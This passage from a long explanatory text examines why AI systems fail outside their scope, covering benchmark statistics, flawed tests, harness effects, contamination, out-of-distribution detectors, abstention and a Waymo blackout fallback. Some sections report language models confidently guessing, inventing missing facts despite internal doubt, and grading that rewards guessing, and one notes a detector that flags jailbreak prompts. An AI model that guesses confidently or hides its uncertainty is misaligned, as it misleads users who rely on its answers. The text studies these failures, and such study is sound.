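4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 6.3 points.
5. The interval for the fall is therefore 8 ± 6.3, or roughly 2 to 14 points.

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true fall. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be anywhere from trivial to nearly twice what the clinic measured. Halving the margin would take four times as many problems, or 800 in each set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of statistical treatment for language model tests, whose results are often noisy.

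The calculation changes if the two sets are not independent. In a perturbation test, the same 200 problems appear in an original and a changed form. If 20 of them go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the fall is still 8 points, but its standard error is √(24 − 16² ÷ 200) ÷ 200, or 2.4 points, and the interval narrows to about 3 to 13. Related problems within a set widen the interval. If each set consists of 40 problems in five versions that always pass or fail together, it holds only 40 independent results, and the interval is about −6 to 22, which includes zero.

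Testers who compare many groups can also find falls in score that are due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A clinic that finds a fall in one group out of 20 should test that group again on new problems.

### Harder problems and the rebuilt ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original process as closely as they could. They took photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. Accuracy on the new images was typically 11 to 14 points lower. The best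 model on the old images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point, so chance can't explain the drops.

Each extra point on the old test images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old images, as some suspected, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. This is good evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting, although Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the results would have looked the same if overfitting had lowered every model's new score by the same amount.

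They then examined how the choice of images affected the scores. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its label. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled images from all of them:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
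| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first set was supposed to be as easy as the original, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use two piles of coins to explain why it wasn't. The coins in one pile always land heads, while those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins have the same record as the ones that always land heads. But on the next ten flips, the fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

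Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some unclear ones got a high selection frequency by luck. This was more common among the new candidates than among the original images, which had already passed an earlier selection. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

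Most of the fall was therefore associated with images that fewer people matched to their labels, though a careful person might still get them right. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified both sets with similar accuracy. On this evidence, the new images were harder for the models than for people, which is a sign of brittleness. The clinic could make the same comparison by giving both sets of problems to a few nurses.

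### Accuracy on the line

When people's scores are not available, a tester can compare a model with other models by plotting each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this in experiments with more than 3,000 trained models and found that on many distribution shifts the points lay close to a single line. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the new scores. Changing the type of model, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

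The line is straightest on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues suggest an explanation in which every problem has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the new problems are harder on average but vary just as much in difficulty, every model moves down the probit scale by the same distance.

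Moving down by that distance lowers some models' scores by more points than it lowers others. On the probit scale, 92% is 1.405 and 84% is 0.994, so the clinic's model has moved down by 0.411. A weaker model that scores 76% on the ordinary problems starts at 0.706. The same drop takes it to 0.295, which is about 62%. It loses 14 points and the stronger model loses 8, but under these assumptions they are equally brittle.

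Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. They imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. On the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet, the predicted score is 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points:

| | Old score | Predicted new score | Actual new score | Effective robustness |
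|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 68.6% | 75% | +6.4 points |
| Second model | 90% | 79.7% | 76% | −3.7 points |

The first model is more robust, but the second still gets slightly more of the new images right, so it is the better choice for use on those images. Robustness training can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to an image. On a set of neighbouring video frames, these models scored 6.7 points above the line on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50 models.

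Across 204 models, most techniques intended to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which put several models 1 to 2 points above the line. However, one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

A model on the line is no more brittle than others of its kind, but they may all be brittle. If every model in the comparison relies on the same cue, all their scores will drop when that cue is missing. Comparing the model with people can reveal a shared weakness that comparing it only with similar models cannot.

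### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. On the WILDS tumour images, models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. A laboratory at the new hospital could not have used the scores from familiar hospitals to choose a good model.

Models that score higher on the original test sometimes score lower on the new one. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For many standard models, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60% to 80% lowered it on these images by about 20 points. The researchers had looked for images with this effect, so the result shows only that a reversal is possible. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found further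 cases in published results, including three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Shortcuts are common in the training data for that task, and the new tests differed sharply from that data.

Wrong labels can also reverse the usual pattern, in which models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models were trained on satellite images that included some wrong labels and a cue that was less reliable in the new data. The models that did better on the familiar data did worse on the new data. The usual pattern returned when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones.

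Models that score higher on familiar data can also score higher on a new test set as a whole, but lower on most of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the models' scores on familiar and new images was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of them. Models that scored higher on familiar images generally did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

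This can happen because a correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far they move. Suppose a better model's accuracy falls from 80% to 79% for the 77% of patients, but rises from 70% to 80% for the rest. Its overall accuracy rises from 77.7% to 79.2%, even though it is slightly less accurate for most patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for a negative correlation, and the search could have produced one by chance. To guard against this, they measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The subset's size varied greatly between datasets, and it made up only 6% of one collection of photographs and drawings.

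*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that accuracy on new data tracks accuracy on the original data in many popular tests because harmful shortcuts still work on the new data. If so, a hospital that suspects a model relies on a particular shortcut, such as the presence of a chest tube, should measure the model's accuracy on patients without one, however closely the two accuracies track each other overall.

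### Faults in the test

A score also falls when the grading program marks a correct answer wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in published software. A model reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and automated tests then accept or reject the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

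They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution. One set, for example, tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

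OpenAI audited only 138 problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. Those faults affect 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so much of the remaining gap to 100% may have been due to faults in the test rather than limits of the models.

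OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Reviewing only the failures also biases the score, because corrections can only raise it, so the clinic should have someone check a sample of the answers marked right as well.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared reasoning models with standard versions on puzzles of increasing size. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well with shorter outputs. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The paper presents this as a fundamental limitation that reasoning only delays.

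*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disk answer needs more than 300,000 tokens, which may exceed a model's output limit. The Comment also argues that the automatic marking did not account for puzzles that had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle with jealous couples, for instance, a boat for three cannot take six couples across.

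Its third objection is that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution may only repeat one simple rule. Length alone can also make accuracy collapse, as it can with long word problems. At 99.9% accuracy per move, with independent errors, a model would complete the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle almost never.

A defender of the Apple paper can reply that an output limit explains only the failures in which the answer reached that limit. A model that makes an illegal move on the hundredth line still had plenty of room left. The failures on solvable puzzles also remain after the unsolvable ones are removed. The Comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves, but a defender can object that a model may have memorised the program for a famous puzzle and still be unable to follow the procedure itself.

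The position of the first wrong move would help settle the disagreement about output limits. The language model Claude Opus wrote most of the Comment, according to its acknowledgements, but anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution. The Comment's objections undermine the claim of a fundamental limitation, but they don't show that the models could have solved the longest puzzles. Someone who needs thousands of correct moves in a row still can't rely on a model that makes an error in the first hundred. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the points at which they failed are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

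### The software around the model

A harness is the program that passes a test's problems to a model and returns its answers. Changing it can change the score as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently it solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for one model with two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

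| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. Astra's 62.7% with this harness is therefore the score to compare with other models' Standard scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with that support, and a company that builds its own software around Astra without those features should not expect the same result.

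OpenAI had raised the issue in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

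The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's, but the 37 points between Astra's two scores come mainly from the harness.

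The clinic should therefore run both sets of problems through the software its staff will use. If someone updated that software between the two tests, the clinic should repeat the first test before attributing a lower score to the new problems.

### Scores inflated by familiar problems

The opposite error is to trust a high score that is partly due to test problems appearing in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 84% of problems of a certain kind, but half of a published test was in its training data and it gets all of that half right. It scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 84% = 92% on the test. On new problems of the same kind it scores 84%, an 8-point drop even though its ability hasn't changed.

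In the SWE-bench audit, OpenAI found evidence of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One problem required a setting called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting was added to the software around version 4.1.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, adapting its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest published examples by hand. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't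 measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

A model that can't recite a problem may still have benefited from seeing it, so a better check is to write new problems of equal difficulty and keep them private. The clinic could use cases recorded after the model's training cutoff. If the model does worse on these new cases than on equally difficult published ones, the published score was probably too high.

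### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation for the fall | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The 95% interval for the fall includes zero, and the fall disappears in a larger test. |
| Harder problems | People's scores fall by a similar amount on the same problems. |
| Faulty test | Reviewers find correct answers marked wrong, or problems with no solution. |
| Output limit | Answers are correct up to the point where they stop, and more space restores the score. |
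| Surrounding software | The same model recovers on the same problems with a different harness. |
| Contaminated first score | The model does better on published problems than on private ones of equal difficulty, and can recite some of them. |
| Lost shortcut | Accuracy falls mainly on cases without the cue, even if the overall score holds up. |
| Brittleness | People do about as well as before, and the system's fall remains after the test, the software and the first score have passed their checks. |

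## Keeping a system within its scope in use

McCarthy complained that expert systems usually did not recognise their own limitations. Testing before deployment can find many of those limits, but it can't stop a nurse from entering a case beyond them.

The computer scientist Alan Bundy argued in Communications of the ACM that AI systems need an internal model of their scope and limitations, so that they can warn users when a case falls outside that scope, and that designers should have a duty to provide those warnings. He was writing after the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he thought that people ascribe too much intelligence to narrow systems. They expect a machine that wins at Go to be clever in other ways, as a human champion probably would be, and so they trust narrow systems with problems those systems can't handle. A medical program might then recommend the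 wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover.

A partial model of this kind can still miss important cases, as MYCIN's list of organisms did with cholera. For a fuller model, designers have to write the limits as rules or estimate them from the training data.

### Rules on the input

The simplest check is a rule that a program applies to an input before passing it to the system, much as a calculator returns an error for division by zero. The cholera clinic could accept only weights between 2 and 200 kilograms and only the dehydration grades in its guideline. An X-ray department could reject files from any scanner that was missing from the training data. These rules take almost no computation, and when one rejects an input, the user gets a reason they can act on.

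Input checks miss errors that satisfy every rule. If a nurse enters a patient's weight of 132 pounds as 132 kilograms, the number is still well within the allowed range. Comparing it with the patient's last recorded weight would expose the error, but only if the patient has a record and someone anticipated this kind of mistake. Rules also work poorly for X-rays and free text, which have few properties that a simple range can describe. For these inputs, developers use numbers from inside the model.

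### Top probability and energy

A classifier gives each category a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest probability to test whether an input resembles the training data. According to Suresh and colleagues, they found that this probability tends to be lower for inputs unlike the training data. The program flags an input if its largest probability falls below a threshold.

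The energy score, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same raw scores but skips the division. It is minus the natural logarithm of the total, so a higher energy means a less familiar input. An invented classifier for three animals shows the difference:

| Input | Raw scores (cat, dog, horse) | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | −6.02 |
| Blurred photograph of a cat | 2, 1.5, 1 | 50.6% | −2.68 |
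| Chest X-ray | 1, −3, −4 | 97.6% | −1.02 |

The X-ray gets the same top probability as the clear photograph because the division leaves only the differences between the scores, which are the same for both images. The classifier detects little evidence of any animal in the X-ray, but less of a dog or a horse than of a cat. Energy also depends on the overall size of the scores, so it separates the two inputs.

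Both methods fail when an unfamiliar input produces a high raw score for the wrong reason. The skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink could give a high cancer score to any marked patch of skin, including kinds absent from its training data. The top probability would then be high and the energy low, so neither check would flag the image.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach uses the network's features, the internal numbers from which it calculates its final scores, instead of the scores themselves. Lee and colleagues recorded the average features of each category in the training data and how much the features vary. Their detector measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest category's average, using the Mahalanobis distance, which is expressed in units of that variation.

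If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input 5 units from a category's average on both is 5 standard deviations away on the first and half a standard deviation away on the second. Its distance is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02, nearly all of it from the first feature, which normally varies less. The full formula also adjusts for relationships between features. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest training examples instead of to the category's average.

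This method can't detect a difference that the network never learned to represent. If a network distinguishes cats from dogs mainly by their ears, the features of a fox with dog-like ears may fall among those of dogs. The method can also flag harmless differences. A new scanner might shift every image's features without making the diagnoses worse, and the chest X-ray network from the NIH ranked patients better in Hanoi than at the NIH. The method also can't detect a change in the right answers, such as a new definition of sepsis.

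Suresh and colleagues built a similar detector for language models from their sparse autoencoder. The detector's score combines the autoencoder's error in reproducing the model's internal state with the activation strength of rarely used features. It can flag a prompt before the model starts to answer, and it picked out prompts that had got round a model's safety training. But it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

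### Detectors on close and distant inputs

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. The OpenOOD benchmark reports AUC separately for unfamiliar images close to the training data and for those far from it. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the photographs in CIFAR-10 count as close because they show other everyday things, while the handwritten digits in MNIST count as far.

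In the table below, the top-probability results come from *AOE* (2026) and the Mahalanobis results from *RankOOD* (2025). The last two rows are for a newer detector that uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026).

| Familiar images | Detector | AUC, close images | AUC, distant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top probability | 0.880 | 0.907 |
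| CIFAR-100 | Top probability | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 0.842 (CIFAR-10) | 0.9997 (digits) |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | 0.842 (unfamiliar objects) | 0.967 (textures) |

The first three rows are averages over several test sets and the last two show one set each, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In the last two, results for close and distant images differ greatly. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and a threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly, the CLIP-based detector misclassified 0.01% of the other group for the digits but 60.1% for CIFAR-10. This detector is weakest just outside a system's scope, where the system is brittle. Distant images are not always easier to detect, though, since top probability did slightly worse on them than on close ones for CIFAR-100.

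The ranking of the methods changes too. Mahalanobis distance was far behind top probability on CIFAR-100, but *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that it did better on close images with ImageNet as the familiar set, with an AUC of 0.790 compared with 0.735 for top probability and 0.624 for energy. Energy did worst there, although it fixes an obvious flaw in top probability. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that some detectors did well on distant images and poorly on close ones, while energy scores tended to do the reverse. A laboratory therefore has to test a detector with its own network and its own out-of-scope cases, including some that its staff might mistake for ordinary ones.

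### Withholding the least confident answers

Instead of judging whether an input is familiar, a system can abstain when its confidence in the answer is low. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The clinic ranks the answers by confidence and passes the 200 least confident to a doctor. Later the patients change, and the model makes 400 errors, many of them with high confidence:

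| | Ordinary cases | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong answers among the 200 withheld | 70 | 25 |
| Wrong answers among the 800 given | 30 | 375 |
| Error rate of the answers given | 3.75% | about 47% |

In ordinary use, the rule cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.75%, but it also sends the doctor 130 answers that were right. After the shift, the rule does worse than withholding 200 answers at random, because the model is now less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Random withholding would have removed about 80 errors and left 40% of the remaining answers wrong.

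The clinic cannot detect the rise in errors from the number of withheld answers, because the rule still withholds 200. A fixed confidence threshold would help slightly, since a sudden change in how many answers fall below it can alert the clinic. But that number might stay the same, so the clinic also needs to check some of the answers it accepts. In a random sample of 20 accepted answers, it would expect fewer than one error normally and about nine after the shift.

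Evaluating how well a system abstains requires two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Both are needed because a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing.

### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain in ordinary words, by saying that they don't know or by asking for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. A reliable model should ask for the dog's weight.

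The models recognised that nearly all the questions in one set of unsolved problems were unanswerable, but they recognised almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical set. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. Two models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24% less than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. Small differences between models mean little, because the responses were classified by a language model that was 88% accurate on a sample labelled by people.

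*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to act on that information. This complicates Bundy's proposal, because a system may contain some information about its limits and still not warn anyone.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing. Some errors come from the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model at that stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while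 abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer.

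The arithmetic is sound, and *Nature* published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but not how much that grading contributes to models' guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and companies could change their own training rewards without waiting for public benchmarks to change. The drop in abstention after reasoning training at least fits the explanation, because that training typically rewards right answers.

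### Results from 2026

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer, openly downloadable models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with the key reference removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief".

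The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their selective risk rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. About three quarters of all wrong answers expressed no doubt, and only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated the model's assumptions. A user could not have relied on the wording to spot the guesses. But the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and they tested no closed models.

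The grading problem also arose by accident in the study itself. Its two human raters agreed closely, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions before the analysis.

The strongest models have improved on a test that penalises guessing. The AA-Omniscience index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. In later tables from Artificial Analysis, the leading score was 33, then 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

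A model can raise this score by knowing more or by guessing less. Subtracting the index from a model's accuracy gives its approximate share of wrong answers, and whatever remains is the share it declined:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Of every hundred questions, GPT-5.5 failed to get 43 right, and it gave a wrong answer to 37 of those, or 86%. Claude Fable 5.1 guessed less, at about 69%, but most of its lead came from knowing more. At one stage MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of such guesses, at 1%, so a low rate alone is not evidence of competence. The index takes off only one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, and a clinic calculating doses would need a much higher target.

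Developers are also training models to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to give "I don't know" as its final answer, which a program can detect without interpreting the wording. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that how much reasoning training reduces a model's tendency to abstain depends on what the training rewards. A buyer can test whether a model abstains with little effort by asking about made-up diseases or drugs, because *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

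### When the fallback fails

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and others in the middle of intersections, where cars had to swerve around them.

The cars had detected that the traffic signals were dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may request a confirmation check before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars were delayed, so the 7,000 crossings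 don't show how often the fallback failed.

A fallback that works for isolated problems can fail when one event affects every machine. For example, a remote team that helps driverless cars might be able to answer 600 requests an hour and usually receive 100. If a blackout raises that to 900 while the team works at the same rate, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, a car that stops will wait an hour behind 600 earlier requests.

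The fallback may also depend on whatever has just failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of cars stalled. Some stalled taxis blocked others. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, staff who handle each car separately may be unable to clear such a jam because certain cars have to move first.

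Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, the city's mayor had called the chief executive to ask the company to take the cars off the road immediately, and later said it needed to be "more proactive". Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it would revise its confirmation checks and emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

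The outage information should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut. It helps less in other kinds of emergency, when the cars might again all request help at once. In those cases, a car needs something safe to do when no answer comes, such as pulling over after a set time.

The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its doctor may be able to review 200 of every 1,000 cases in a quiet month, but an outbreak would bring more patients and probably more uncertain answers when the doctor has the least time to review them. A printed chart of fluid volumes by weight would still work without the doctor or the network.

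### Boxing in a deployment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks would limit where a system operates so that it meets fewer surprises. Without such limits, he argues in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, there is always a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. Chess programs could overcome their special cases with computing power because the board and pieces never change. But roads have blizzards, tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam, which human drivers handle with abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A system without those abilities needs training for every such event.

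Brooks also claims that language models cannot reason at all. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest models' results in 2026, but his case for boxing doesn't depend on that claim. A more relevant problem is that failures can go unnoticed even in a closed world. Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, yet KataGo had a weakness that went unnoticed for years. A box reduces the number of situations that testers have to cover, but it doesn't guarantee that the system handles all of them.

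Users may drift beyond the tasks a system was designed for. Brooks's first law gives a reason to expect this, which is that people who see a system perform one task immediately overestimate its competence at related ones. A nurse who has received correct adult doses from a system for months may start asking it about infants, and each good answer makes the next question outside its scope seem safer. The consultants who accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4 show that skilled people can make this mistake, although that experiment did not follow them over time.

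A system is most likely to drift out of its scope when the limits are written only in a manual. If the clinic gives its staff an open chat window and tells them to use it only for adult cholera patients, nothing stops them from asking other questions. A form that accepts a weight in kilograms, an age and a dehydration grade, and refuses anyone under 18, is much harder to misuse by accident. Staff can still enter a false age or turn to a general chatbot on their own phones, and they have more reason to do so if the form rejects patients without telling them where else to go. Each refusal should therefore name the doctor or chart to use instead, and the clinic should keep a log of refusals. If many of them concern infants, the staff have a need that the system doesn't meet.

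## Widening a system's competence

If the clinic's log shows that staff keep asking about infants, the clinic could extend the system to cover infants instead of having it refuse those cases. Fewer patients would then fall outside the system's competence, but it would do just as badly as before on cases nobody had planned for, such as a cholera patient with kidney failure.

Widening the range of tasks a system can handle makes it less brittle only if its competence also declines more gradually outside that range. Digital's engineers spent years adding rules to R1, but each new type of computer still required more. Researchers have tried three broader remedies: adding general knowledge by hand, training on very varied data, and connecting one system to others.

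### Writing in general knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum began with their Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task, and much less because of its general reasoning methods. Their evidence included Dendral, a Stanford program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. One compound with 20 carbon atoms had 42,867,912 possible three-dimensional arrangements. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14.7 million. Adding rules for reading one instrument, along with some basic chemistry, left about 1.07 million, and adding rules for reading a second instrument left one.

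Highly specific knowledge gives a program depth but is useless outside its subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore added the Breadth Hypothesis, which says that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often depends on the ability to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and to reason by analogy from a distant field.

One illustration of the need for general knowledge is a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The program has no rule about cars. If it also held the facts that a car is a machine and that only living things get diseases, it could reject the diagnosis without such a rule.

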